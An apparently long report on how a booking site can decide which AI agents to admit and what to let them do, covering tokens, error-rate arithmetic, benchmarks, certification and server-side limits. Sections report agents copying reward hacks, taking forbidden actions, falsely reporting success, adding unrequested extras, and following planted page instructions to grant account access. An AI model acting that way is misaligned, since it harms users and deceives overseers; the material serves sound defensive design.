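PACT would suit the booking site for searches and for holding rooms. It is less useful for the booking itself, because a token from a shop doesn't show that the traveller authorised this agent to spend €280 in Lisbon, or that the agent is still following the traveller's instructions. The site would also need a delegation token, and the traveller would then no longer be anonymous to it.

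The harder problem is deciding who may issue the tokens. The usual objection is gatekeeping, the word Montti (2026) uses in the headline of *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare’s AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative*. Cloudflare answers that each site should decide which issuers to trust, issuers should be able to gain and lose a reputation, and no single gatekeeper should control who takes part.

That will be difficult. A token is useful only if many sites accept it, and a site that doesn't want to research hundreds of issuers will accept the few it has heard of. Privacy Pass makes this worse because sites can't use it to report how good an issuer's tokens were, so a new issuer can't show that its checks work. Cloudflare's existing programme for bots isn't an encouraging model either. Agent Community complained in 2025 that operators needed a minimum volume of traffic to get on the list, which a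 person running one agent at home could never reach.

The booking site knows which issuer signed each token, so it could count how often the holds backed by each issuer go wrong and stop accepting tokens from the worst ones. But this brings back a version of the problem with OpenAI's signature. The site can't tell which of an issuer's customers misbehaved, so the honest ones lose access with the rest. A strict limit on what one token can do, such as holding a single room for an hour, at least keeps the damage small enough that the site rarely needs to drop an issuer.

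Cloudflare also admits that a system that lets people prove things about themselves can turn into one that requires them to. A token that now means "solved a CAPTCHA" could later mean "owns a recent phone" or "has an Apple or Google account", and people without those would lose access. Cloudflare's proposed test is whether anyone in the world could still build their own device and browser, use any operating system, and get onto the web. It says "we should stop" if approval from particular device makers becomes the only signal that works.

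It argues for going ahead anyway because sites already demand identification, and without anonymous proofs they will rely on fingerprints and compulsory accounts. This is plausible, given how many sites turned agents away in the autumn, but it depends on sites giving up the older methods. A site could easily ask for a PACT token and still record fingerprints.

Some people will have no issuer to vouch for them, because they are young, have just moved to another country or avoid large platforms. The booking site can accept a small refundable deposit from their agents instead, although it would learn more about them from a deposit paid by card than from a token.

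## When is an agent reliable enough to admit?

An agent can give the booking site a valid signature from its operator and a delegation token from the traveller, and still book the wrong weekend. No agent is right every time, so the site has to decide what error rate to accept for each action. An agent that gets one booking in twenty wrong may still be worth admitting, but one that sends one payment in twenty to the wrong bank account is not.

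### A break-even error rate

A simple rule can put numbers on this. It is an illustration, not an established standard. For one kind of action, let

- *e* be the share of actions that the agent gets wrong,
- *v* be what the service gains from a correct action, compared with turning the agent away,
- *L* be what the service loses from a wrong one,
- *r* be the share of that loss it can recover, for example by voiding the booking,
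- *c* be the cost of checking each action.

The agent is worth admitting for that action when

(1 − *e*)*v* > *e*(1 − *r*)*L* + *c*.

The left side is the average gain per action, and the right side is the average loss the service can't recover plus the cost of the check. (*L* is the cost of a wrong order, which was *c* in the earlier formula about refusing agents.) If checking costs nothing, the agent breaks even at an error rate of *v* / (*v* + (1 − *r*)*L*).

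With the same invented figures as before, a correct booking earns the site €20 and a wrong one costs it €200. The site breaks even if 20/220, or 9.1%, of the agent's bookings are wrong. If the site can recover 80% of the loss by cancelling in time and reselling the room, a wrong booking costs it only €40, and the break-even error rate rises to 33%.

A hotel owner might also ask an agent to change the bank account where the site sends the hotel's payments. This saves the site perhaps €2 of staff time, but a wrong account could cost it €5,000. The site therefore breaks even if the agent gets 0.04% of these changes wrong, or one in 2,500.

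A check is worth adding if it saves the site more than it costs. When an agent gets 12% of bookings wrong, the site loses an average of €6.40 per booking. If a confirmation page lets travellers correct half of those mistakes and costs €1 per booking, mostly because some customers abandon their bookings, the site earns an average of €5.80 after that cost.

The results depend heavily on how the service counts *v* and *L*. Setting *v* at €20 assumes that refused travellers never come back. If 60% of them do, as in the earlier example, *v* is €8 and the break-even rate falls to 3.8%. A site might count only its own loss, say €30, and ignore the €170 that the hotel loses on an empty room. With *v* at €20, it would then admit agents with error rates of up to 40%, and the hotels would bear most of the loss from their errors.

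### How many trials are enough?

The site can see only how many actions an agent has taken and, at best, how many went wrong. It can't observe the agent's error rate directly.

An agent with error rate *e* gets *n* actions in a row right with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. At an error rate of 9.1%, this probability first falls below 5% at 32 actions. After 32 correct bookings in a row, the site can therefore be 95% confident that the agent's error rate is below 9.1%. Dividing 3 by the error rate gives roughly the number of error-free actions needed.

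| Action | Gain if correct | Loss if wrong | Share recovered | Break-even error rate | Error-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking | €20 | €200 | 80% | 33% | 8 |
| Booking | €20 | €200 | None | 9.1% | 32 |
| Change of payout account | €2 | €5,000 | None | 0.04% | About 7,500 |

Even a good agent may need more than 32 trials to pass this test, because a single wrong booking raises the number required to 51. An agent with a true error rate of 2%, which is much better than the site needs, has only a 52% chance of making 32 bookings without a mistake.

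The site can afford to test the agent on real bookings. Even an agent that got 20% of them wrong would cost the site only about €770 over 32 bookings, and the site would probably stop the trial before then.

The site can't do the same with payout accounts. If each of its 5,000 hotels changed its account once every five years, and one agent handled every change, the site would need seven and a half years to collect 7,500 changes. It would do better to reduce the loss. If it recovered 99% of the loss by holding back the first payment to a new account and asking the hotel to confirm the account, the break-even rate would rise to 3.8% and 77 trials would be enough.

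### How consistent are current agents?

Published scores usually measure how often a model is right on one try, but service operators care more about whether it will be right every time.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models' scores fall when they must be right every time. It uses 136 groups of four closely related questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five of 18 models were right 96–98% of the time on a single try. When a model had to answer all four versions correctly four times each, the same five averaged 85.8%. This requirement also widened small gaps between models. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind the leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a single try and 29.4 points behind on all sixteen.

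Errors accumulate in a similar way over the steps of a booking. If a booking takes ten steps and the agent gets each one right 98% of the time, only 82% of bookings will be right, unless the agent notices and corrects its mistakes. To keep wrong bookings below the 9.1% limit, it needs to get just over 99% of the steps right.

These results probably understate how well the models would do on ordinary questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. The models also answered in one go and used no websites. But the types of error are relevant to booking. The model had misread an image in 73% of the wrong answers, which is a problem for agents that work from screenshots. About 40% of the failures were near misses, with a number off by one or a single wrong element. A mistake like that on a booking form could reserve the wrong night.

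Tests on real websites are harder to interpret. *WebFovea* (2026) ran an agent on 100 tasks that involved finding information on live sites. It answered about 55 correctly, counting the best result from any version of the agent. The reference answer was out of date or used a different definition for 13 tasks, and the researchers' network couldn't reach the site for 16. The agent itself was responsible for only about 13 failures. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) warns that changing content and open-ended tasks make comparisons between web agents inconclusive. Even on a fixed set of tasks, two runs of the same agent can have nearly the same average score but fail on different tasks, according to *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026).

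*CoworkerBench* (2026) tested agents on simulated office work. The best agent, which used GPT-6.2 Astra, solved 68.2% of tasks on a single run. Of the 94 tasks it attempted three times, it solved 84% at least once but only 50% all three times.

The booking site can't use any of these failure rates directly as *e*. An agent that gives up and leaves costs the site almost nothing, whereas one that books the wrong room costs it €200, and most tests count both as failures. *CoworkerBench* also records whether the agent took a forbidden action. Of the 32 tasks that the best agent solved on some runs but not others, 16 had a failed run in which it took such an action, such as making an advertiser an offer that nobody had approved.

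Agents can also fail without anyone noticing. *StressWeb* (2026) found that web agents may stop too early and confidently report success. For example, a traveller might believe they had a room when the booking site had recorded only an abandoned search.

### Errors that the site can prevent

Some errors come from unclear user requests. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) had agents repeat the same computer tasks and found that their reliability depended partly on how clearly the task was specified. They suggest letting agents ask questions. The site can help by showing the agent what a vague request leaves open, such as whether "two nights from Friday" means this Friday or the next.

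An agent's reliability also depends heavily on the site's design. *Designing Agent-Ready Websites for AI Web Agents* (2026) compared an ordinary test site with a version built to be easy for software to read and use. Agents passed 74 of 150 runs on the ordinary site (49%) and 134 of 150 on the other (89%). In many of the failures on the ordinary site, the agent got the answer broadly right but missed a constraint or left out information. The errors on the easier site were mostly wrong choices in complicated tasks, which a clearer page can't entirely prevent.

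One of the models in that study, GPT-4.1, is well over a year old, so newer agents may gain less. Still, an improvement of 40 percentage points is larger than the site could expect from being selective about operators. The result also means that an agent's error rate depends on the site, so a good record with an airline is only weak evidence of how the agent will handle a hotel's date picker.

### Why a clean record is weaker than it looks

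The figure of 32 trials assumes that each booking is an independent test, but 32 copies of one agent share a model and tend to make the same mistakes. In *CoworkerBench*, the best agent solved 84% of tasks at least once in three runs and 50% every time. If it had had a 68.2% chance on every task, independently each time, those figures would have been about 97% and 32%. The agent must therefore have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others. A hundred correct bookings of double rooms may reveal little about how well an agent would book a family room with a cot.

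Agents from different companies can share weaknesses too. In one group of questions written by Kelly and colleagues, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. Of the 108 answers to that version, 78 were wrong, compared with 11 wrong answers across the other three versions combined. *CogGym* (2026), which compares models with people in published psychology experiments, found that models from Anthropic and Google tended to succeed and fail on the same experiments. Admitting agents from five operators instead of one therefore probably spreads the risk less than it seems to.

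Updates make an agent's record out of date. Of the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested, 16 came out after they finished collecting questions in late July. On their strictest measure, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 49.7% and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 73.7%. An operator can also make an agent worse without changing its name. When the researchers reduced how much Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned before answering, its score fell from 80.5% to 63.1%. An operator might do the same overnight to save money, and its signature would stay the same.

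A bad update can be expensive because it affects every copy of an agent at once. If 5,000 travellers a month book through one agent and an update makes it swap the day and the month, about 36% of check-in dates would be wrong but still look valid. The site would take about 60 wrong bookings a day, at a cost of €12,000, and might not notice until somebody complained.

The site can limit this by giving recent bookings more weight and by running its own tests. It could ask each popular agent to make the same 32 bookings every week on a copy of the site. It would know the right answers in advance, which it never does with a real customer. These tests would miss unusual requests but catch swapped dates within a week.

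### Cheating that spreads between agents

Testing agents one at a time can also miss behaviour they pick up from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents solved programming problems that each included a faulty test, which a program could pass only by cheating. Their instructions forbade cheating. Agents running on one OpenAI model cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. When agents could read a shared record and saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated.

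Rejecting a cheat afterwards did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw the cheats still cheated. In another, a note saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest agents worked better. With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

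Something similar could happen at the booking site if an operator's agents share notes about websites. One agent might discover that a staff discount code works for everybody and write this down. If the site accepts a booking made with the code, the next agent has a method and a sign that it's allowed. Cancelling the booking later wouldn't remove the note, so the site should also disable the code.

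An agent with a clean record from working alone could behave differently once it starts to share a memory with others, though the experiments don't establish that it will. Every task in the experiments was a programming problem, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Agents that work for different travellers may never see each other's work. The model also matters, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat.

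### Building and discarding a reputation

A dishonest operator can build a good record to exploit it later. If the site counts a booking as correct once someone has paid, a fraudster can make 32 refundable bookings, cancel them all, and appear reliable at almost no cost. If the site counts only completed stays, the same record might cost €1,600 (32 nights at €50 each). That would deter a fraudster who hopes to gain a few hundred euros, but not one who could then redirect a €5,000 payout. A site therefore shouldn't rely on an agent's booking record when deciding whether to let it change bank details.

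Operators can also try many times. An agent with a 9.1% error rate has about a 5% chance of completing 32 bookings without a mistake, so someone who registers it under 20 names can expect one to pass by luck. An operator whose name has gained a bad reputation can return under a new one.

Unless a new agent is tied to a known person or company, the site has to allow for the possibility that it belongs to someone who has cheated there before. This protects the site, but it means that an honest developer with a new agent has to start with small, cancellable bookings, however good the agent is.

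### Certificates and track records

A certificate could spare the newcomer some of this. Chan and colleagues propose certifying agents by making, verifying and, if necessary, revoking claims about them, such as which data an agent collects, which tools it can use and how much it may do without asking. The claims would apply to one running copy of an agent, because copies can have different users and behave differently. A service could then refuse agents that lack certain safeguards, much as browsers warn people about websites without encryption.

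| | Certificate | Track record |
|---|---|---|
| Useful on the first visit? | Yes | No |
| What it is based on | An examination by a third party | The agent's past actions on the site |
| After an update | Needs a new examination | Needs new actions |
| How to cheat | Find a lenient certifier, or behave well only during the examination | Build a cheap history, or start again under a new name |
| Who bears the cost | Usually the operator | The service, through early mistakes |

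Certificates are best suited to facts that a service can't observe, such as whether an agent stores passport numbers, and less suited to error rates. An agent under examination may also aim to pass instead of doing the task properly. In Vaid's experiments, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated when they were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Only 4 of 68 agents working in teams cheated when they weren't told this, and they hadn't seen a teammate's work either.

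### The TRUSTe case

Websites provide an earlier example. From the late 1990s, an organisation called TRUSTe sold seals that websites could display to reassure visitors about privacy. Microsoft and eBay displayed them, and US regulators endorsed such seals as an alternative to detailed rules.

*Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether the seal indicated a trustworthy site. Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites, signed up at each with a fresh email address to count the junk mail, and installed their downloads to look for spyware. He compared about half a million popular sites with the membership lists of TRUSTe and a stricter competitor, BBBOnLine.

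| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

A visitor who avoided sites with the TRUSTe seal would have been slightly safer. This held when Edelman controlled for the sites' popularity, and when he looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail the tests. One company with the seal made advertising software disguised as a printer driver to avoid removal. Another sent 485 emails a week to anyone who signed up.

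Adverse selection explains this. A seal is most valuable to a site that visitors would otherwise have reason to distrust, so if bad sites can easily get one, they will apply more eagerly than good ones. TRUSTe relied largely on its members' own assessments and charged them up to $7,999 a year. In ten years it had revoked two certifications. It concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it received from January 2003 onwards required a member to change anything.

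TRUSTe (2006) disputed the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that all the others had to make changes before they were certified. This is compatible with Edelman's figures, because a process can reject some applicants and still attract worse ones than average. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor tested for things that TRUSTe's rules didn't cover, such as how much email a site sends. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, answers that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good behaviour.

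In 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it had promised between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle. Its chief executive called the problems isolated and said the company had carried out reviews in most cases, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). Annual reviews of AI agents, even if done on time, would miss several new models released between reviews.

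BBBOnLine examined its applicants more carefully. Its better result could be chance, since only three of its members were bad sites, but the difference in method makes a real effect plausible. However, it had issued only 631 certificates, had a backlog of applications, and eventually closed its privacy seal to new applicants. A certifier of agents would also have to choose between examining applicants carefully and certifying enough of them for its list to be useful.

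The booking site can run Edelman's test itself. If certified agents don't make fewer wrong bookings than uncertified ones, the site should ignore the certificate. It can also ask how many applicants the certifier has refused and how many certificates it has withdrawn.

### Monitoring verified bots

Cloudflare's list of verified bots is the closest thing to a widely used certificate for agents. On 16 October, the company announced that it would add a kind of track record. Its *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) describes a system that continues to monitor bots after they join the list.

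Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare Verified bots face trust scores for ignoring site rules*, reports that Cloudflare has a system that measures whether a bot obeys robots.txt and whether it slows down when a site sends the standard reply for "too many requests". Cloudflare will turn these measurements into a "trust band", a range that shows how consistently a bot follows sites' rules. It plans to publish the bands and later let each customer choose how low a bot's band may fall before the site treats that bot differently. The system is already running inside the company, but customers can't use it yet and Cloudflare hasn't said when they can.

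Cloudflare's bot list avoids some of TRUSTe's mistakes. Cloudflare can observe bots across its own network, so it doesn't have to rely on what operators say about themselves. It sells its services to the websites that bad bots harm, although it also rents out remote browsers to agents and therefore rates some of its competitors. It has also been willing to remove a well-known company, taking Perplexity's bot off the list in 2025 because, it said, the bot had tried to get around sites' blocks.

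The two measures are better suited to crawlers than to agents that book rooms. An agent can obey both rules and still book the wrong weekend. Google's agents, which generally ignore robots.txt, could receive a low band no matter how accurately they book.

A wrong rating could do more harm than getting an honest agent blocked. Lee and Elmore, in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, describe planned tools that would let sites feed fake prices or stock levels to malicious bots. If a site used these tools on an honest agent by mistake, a traveller could plan a trip around a room that doesn't exist. The booking site could reasonably use the band to decide how fast an agent may load pages, and use its own record of completed stays to decide what the agent may book.

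## What should an admitted agent be allowed to do?

Once the booking site admits an agent, it has to decide what the agent may do, how often, and when the traveller must approve an action. It can't count on the traveller to have set limits. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents and found no way to set permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode.

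The site also has to enforce its limits on its own servers, because a limit in the agent's instructions works only as long as the agent follows it.

### Limits the site can enforce

A scope is a named permission, such as "search", "book" or "cancel", that comes with a token. The server checks which scope each request needs and refuses the request if the token lacks it. The most useful division is between reading data and changing it. An agent that can only read the traveller's bookings might leak them, but it can't cancel any. The site can give a new agent only read access, then ask the traveller to approve more when the agent first tries to book.

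Caps limit amounts and quantities, for example to €500 per booking and one unpaid room per traveller. The server must check the cap and record the booking in a single step. Otherwise, an agent that sends two requests at the same moment could get both accepted when the cap allows only one.

Rate limits restrict how fast an agent can act. A common method gives each user an allowance of, say, 60 page loads that refills at one per second. An agent can then compare a few dozen hotels quickly but can't keep up that pace for hours.

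The site needs a booking limit for each user and a higher one for each operator. With only an operator limit, one traveller's agent stuck in a loop could use up everyone else's allowance. User limits alone wouldn't stop a faulty update from making thousands of agents book at once, each within its own limit. An operator that brings 5,000 bookings a month makes about 170 a day, so a daily limit of 500 leaves room for busy days. But 500 wrong bookings would still cost €100,000, so the site should alert its staff well before an operator reaches the limit. Rate limits also wouldn't catch an update that swaps the day and the month, because the number of bookings would stay normal.

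Short expiry reduces what a thief can do with a stolen token. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) also tied the token to a secret key that the agent holds, and the service then rejected stolen tokens and replays. Neither measure stops an agent from misusing its own token before the token expires.

The site can delay some actions. If it waits 48 hours before changing a hotel's payout account and tells the hotel at once, the hotel has time to object. The server should check the agent's permission again when the delay ends. Zhou and Zhang (2026) warn in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that the approval may no longer be valid by then, for instance because the user has withdrawn it. Delays don't suit room bookings, since the room might be gone by the time the delay ends.

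Finally, the site can ask the traveller for fresh approval before a serious step, even if the agent already has permission. Security engineers call this step-up approval. The request has to reach the traveller by a route the agent can't use. When Brave's researchers hijacked Comet, the agent read a one-time code in the user's open Gmail. An emailed code or link may therefore not prove that a person approved the step. A prompt on the traveller's phone that requires a fingerprint is safer.

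### What a scope leaves out

Suppose the traveller tells the agent to "book something quiet near the station", but the site's scope is just "book". The agent could book a €400 suite above a nightclub, and the server would accept the request because it is within that scope.

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that OAuth scopes cover kinds of action but not their details. With scopes, a bank can ask a customer whether an agent may make transfers, but not whether it may send $100 to Bob. Adding narrower scopes soon becomes impractical, because every combination of amount, recipient and date would need its own. Some details also aren't known when the user grants permission, such as the amount in "pay a quarter of my Citi balance". Spending caps don't solve the problem either, because a $500 cap would let an agent pay $499 when the user told it to pay $100.

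*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that a scope for reading files doesn't specify the purpose, the relevant documents, who may receive them or how many times the agent may use the permission. The scope also doesn't expire when the task ends.

A delegation token can be more exact, since it can name the dates, room type and maximum price, but it can't easily specify "quiet". The site could let the agent choose a room and then show the traveller the choice, such as a courtyard room 300 metres from the station. The traveller would find it much easier to judge that room than to write a rule for "quiet" in advance.

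Agents can also do more than anyone asked while staying within their permissions. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that did this. An agent that adds breakfast, insurance and an airport transfer to the Lisbon booking would do the same.

Some permissions are dangerous only in combination. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that existing delegation standards don't restrict combinations of permitted actions or consider what an agent has already done. On the booking site, changing an account's email address and cancelling a trip for a refund are both ordinary, but an agent doing both within five minutes looks like theft. The server can record the email change and hold back refunds for the next two days, without knowing what the traveller asked for.

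### Checking a request against the task

A more ambitious approach is to give the service some evidence of the user's task and have it compare each request with that task. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) describes two scenarios in which agents working in a signed-in browser read a page containing a planted two-sentence note. In one, the user had asked only for a summary, but the note claimed that work was blocked until someone cleared an access request. The agents opened the request and gave a third party access to the user's account. In the other, the agents registered an outside address to receive the account's billing data. Agents using Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 followed the notes in all 73 runs.

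Hossen then tried two defences. The first was an instruction to the model that only the user's task could authorise an approval, but seven of ten attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 still succeeded. The second was a check at the service. Before the agent started, the service received a list of the exact approvals the task included, and it refused all others. No attack succeeded in 70 runs, and the agents completed all 73 tasks that called for an approval.

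The zero isn't surprising, because the list was empty in every attack and the test site had no other route to the same result. The more informative findings are that the check never blocked a genuine task and that the agents kept trying after being refused. They sent 103 requests in those 70 runs, so a service has to refuse repeat attempts as well. In 49 of 53 runs of the access scenario, the blocked agent also passed the attack on by advising the user, in its final report, to approve the request. The booking site should therefore tell the traveller directly what it has refused, instead of leaving that to the agent.

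Sharma and colleagues go further by sending the user's task to every service involved. Each service uses its own AI model to work out in advance the exact requests the task should produce. Ordinary software then compares the agent's requests with that list. If an amount depends on another service, such as a bank balance, that service signs the figure so the agent can't change it.

| Safeguard | Unauthorised actions that got through | Effect on legitimate tasks |
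|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the model (Hossen) | 7 of 10 attacks | Agents completed 9 of 10 |
| Service checks a list of approvals (Hossen) | 0 of 70 attacks | Agents completed 73 of 73, but users must restate vague tasks |
| Service checks the task itself (Sharma and colleagues) | 0 of 634 wrong requests | 71 of 100 ran without an extra question to the user; all 100 did once the wording was complete |

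In both studies, security requires users to be specific. Under Hossen's check, "complete any pending setup tasks" authorises nothing, so the service would refuse even a legitimate request until the user restated the task. Hossen didn't measure how often this would happen. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, 29 of the 100 tasks left something unspecified, as "quiet near the station" does.

Sending the task to every service also reduces the user's privacy. One of the paper's test tasks includes the sentence "I don't want to spend more than $80", which the shop would receive before the agent had chosen a product. The running cost is small, at 0.2 to 3.8 cents per task for each service.

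Neither method works unless the service knows that an agent is acting and receives the task by a route that web pages can't tamper with. For most visitors, the booking site meets neither condition. It can still use the simpler check for the few actions that give lasting access to an account, such as connecting another app. An agent could connect an app only if the traveller's delegation token listed that app.

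### A separate entrance

These limits are easier to apply in an agent channel, such as a program interface or a block of network addresses reserved for agents. The service can then set rules that apply only to agents, such as requiring an ID or allowing more time to cancel.

The service can also close the agent channel without shutting out people. Chan and colleagues give the example of a worm, which is text that makes any agent reading it pass it on. On the booking site, an infected agent might post the text as a hotel review, where the next agent would read it. The site could close the agent channel while staff removed the reviews, and customers could still book by hand.

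This works only if agents use the channel. Chan and colleagues suggest attracting them with higher request limits and simpler navigation than the human pages offer. The booking site might limit its ordinary pages to 30 loads a minute, which few people would reach, and allow 300 searches a minute in the channel. The higher limit would attract an agent that compares hundreds of hotels but make little difference to one that books a single room. A free 30-minute hold on a room might be a better offer for that agent.

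If 60% of agent bookings came through the channel, closing it would not stop the other 40%, which would probably include those made by the agents with the most to hide. During an emergency, the site would therefore also have to ask for fresh approval of bookings on its ordinary pages, which would annoy customers but not lock them out. Other kinds of software may use the channel too, but Chan and colleagues consider this a smaller problem because the same rules would apply to that software.

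They warned in 2025 that it could be urgent to encourage agents to use channels built for them, since agents might soon learn to use pages built for humans well enough. Agents have improved a lot since then, so a channel now has to attract them mainly by being faster and cheaper than those pages.

### Are program interfaces faster and more accurate?

*MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, a comparison using four simulated shops, suggests that program interfaces are much faster and cheaper. One of the two it tested used MCP, with each shop defining its own functions. The other, NLWeb, let agents ask a shop questions in plain language and get structured data back.

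| | Ordinary pages | MCP | NLWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 291 seconds | 62 seconds | 53 seconds |
| Average cost of the AI model per task | $0.52 | $0.27 | $0.10 |
| F1 score for filling a cart and checking out | 77 | 92 | 91 |
| F1 score for vague searches | 63 | 59 | 66 |

*MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* found that interfaces hardly helped agents with vague searches. An interface would therefore help the traveller's agent more with booking a particular room than with deciding which room is quiet.

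*MCPWorld* (2025) is a counterexample. Agents that could use only program interfaces completed 53% of its tasks, compared with 71% for agents that could use only the screen and 75% for agents that could use both. The interface-only agents' success rate fell less as tasks became harder, but it started much lower. An agent that can use both can turn to the screen when it has no suitable function. If the booking site's channel can reserve a room but can't add a cot, agents will probably go back to the ordinary pages, where the channel's off switch can't stop them.

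A site can also keep its pages and add descriptions for agents. *webMCP* (2025), a research proposal with almost the same name as Google's WebMCP, did this and cut the text the model had to process by 68% on average. Complex shopping tasks became 13% faster, but simple logins became 20% slower. Adding descriptions may not be worthwhile for a small hotel with a six-field booking form.

### Planted instructions on the site's own pages

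Program interfaces don't remove planted text, because a hotel's description is the same whether an agent gets it from a page or a function. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026) planted instructions in the data that functions returned to an agent. Without a defence, 42 of 80 attacks succeeded. Labels showing where the data came from reduced the number only to 38. When software also removed suspicious text according to fixed rules, 2 succeeded.

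Operators can train their agents to resist such text, but the booking site is better placed to know who wrote each part of its pages. It also earns commission from the hotels that write most of those pages, so it has some responsibility for what they publish. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) defines content as user-generated if anyone other than the site's operator can affect what it displays. By this test, the hotels' names and descriptions are user-generated, and so is the time shown on a review, because the guest chose when to post it.

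*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) uses such labels to hide untrusted text from the agent, which sees a placeholder such as "review" instead. If the agent needs information from the hidden text, it asks a second AI model. That model reads the text but can reply only with a number, a date, a yes or no, or an item from a fixed list, so it can't pass on an instruction to visit another website.

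On ten purpose-built websites, this cost between 1.05 and 1.84 times as much as ordinary browsing, and agents completed as many tasks as before. In a separate test, none of the planted attacks succeeded. The labelling took little work, since 15 to 30 rules per site covered all the untrusted parts of Booking.com, Reddit and GitLab. However, a label protects only agents whose software uses it, and the site can't make operators adopt such software.

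The site can leave the risky text out of its own channel. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) describes a shopping agent that receives each review as two whole numbers. The booking site could ask guests to score the noise from 1 to 5, and calculate the distance to the station from its own map. A hotel can't hide an instruction in a score of 4.2, although it can still get friends to submit false scores. Hotels also couldn't mention anything the site has no field for, such as a view of the river.

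Some manipulation contains no instruction. In *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads*, Davidson, Šakota and colleagues (2026) added a true statement to a product listing, that the product did not contain "blizyester", a word they had made up. An agent that searches the web for the word could find planted pages linking blizyester to disease, and then rate every competing product lower if its listing doesn't say it is blizyester-free. The listing breaks none of the existing rules, which platforms wrote with human readers in mind. The booking site should ban text written to steer AI agents, but its staff will need some judgement to enforce the ban, because an honest hotel may also advertise that it is free of something unfamiliar.

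### When people stop reading approval requests

Asking the traveller to approve everything is unlikely to solve the remaining problems. South's white paper warns that people will approve requests without reading them, and the evidence supports this. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in which it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The share who refused fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 requests.

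Anthropic was arguing for an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had no work of their own at risk. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the agent's request gave the user too little information to judge it.

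*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment closer to the booking site's situation. In August, 113 people who didn't work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day that included a trip to the airport. The agent tried to do seven things nobody had asked for, such as adding $12 travel insurance. People who had to approve every action blocked 60% of these extras, while those who saw only the requests an AI model passed on to them blocked 54%.

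A third group set rules in advance and blocked only 40%. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and chose "ask" for 81% of their rules. When asked, they approved two thirds of the extras. Some may have wanted the insurance, so not every approval was a mistake. But a hotel that gets a complaint about an unwanted extra can't assume that the customer's approval settles the matter.

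The site should rarely ask for approval, and when it does, it should show the traveller enough to decide. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans its agent proposes but only 3% of individual requests, perhaps because a plan is easier to understand. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes approving a whole plan as one way to reduce interruptions, and criticises "Allow this action?" prompts that give no context. For a hotel booking, one screen with the hotel, dates, total price and refund terms would probably help the traveller more than five separate requests.

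### Temporary accounts

Another way to ask only once is to let the agent finish its work in a temporary account that a person can take over. Cloudflare introduced such accounts in June 2026 for agents that build websites. *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents* (Chatterjee, Martinho and Irvine-Broque, 2026) explains that sign-up pages made for people stop any agent that works without someone watching. With a temporary account, the agent can put a site online immediately and send its user a link. The user then has 60 minutes to sign in and claim the account before Cloudflare deletes it and everything in it.

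An agent could abuse temporary accounts by creating them endlessly. Cloudflare therefore limits how fast anyone can create them and requires a calculation for each one. The example in *Claim deployments (temporary accounts)* requires 16 million steps. Temporary accounts also have fewer permissions and less storage than permanent ones.

The booking site could do the same for travellers without an account. The agent would reserve a room and send the traveller a link. The traveller would then have half an hour to sign in and pay before the site released the room. The link needs protection, since anyone who has it can claim the reservation. Unlike with a request for approval, nothing permanent happens if the traveller ignores the link.

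### A policy for the booking site

The following policy combines these limits. The numbers are invented, and a real site would adjust them to its own records.

| Action | What the agent may do by itself | Limits | When the traveller must approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | Search without an account or signature | 300 searches a minute in the agent channel; 30 page loads a minute elsewhere | Never |
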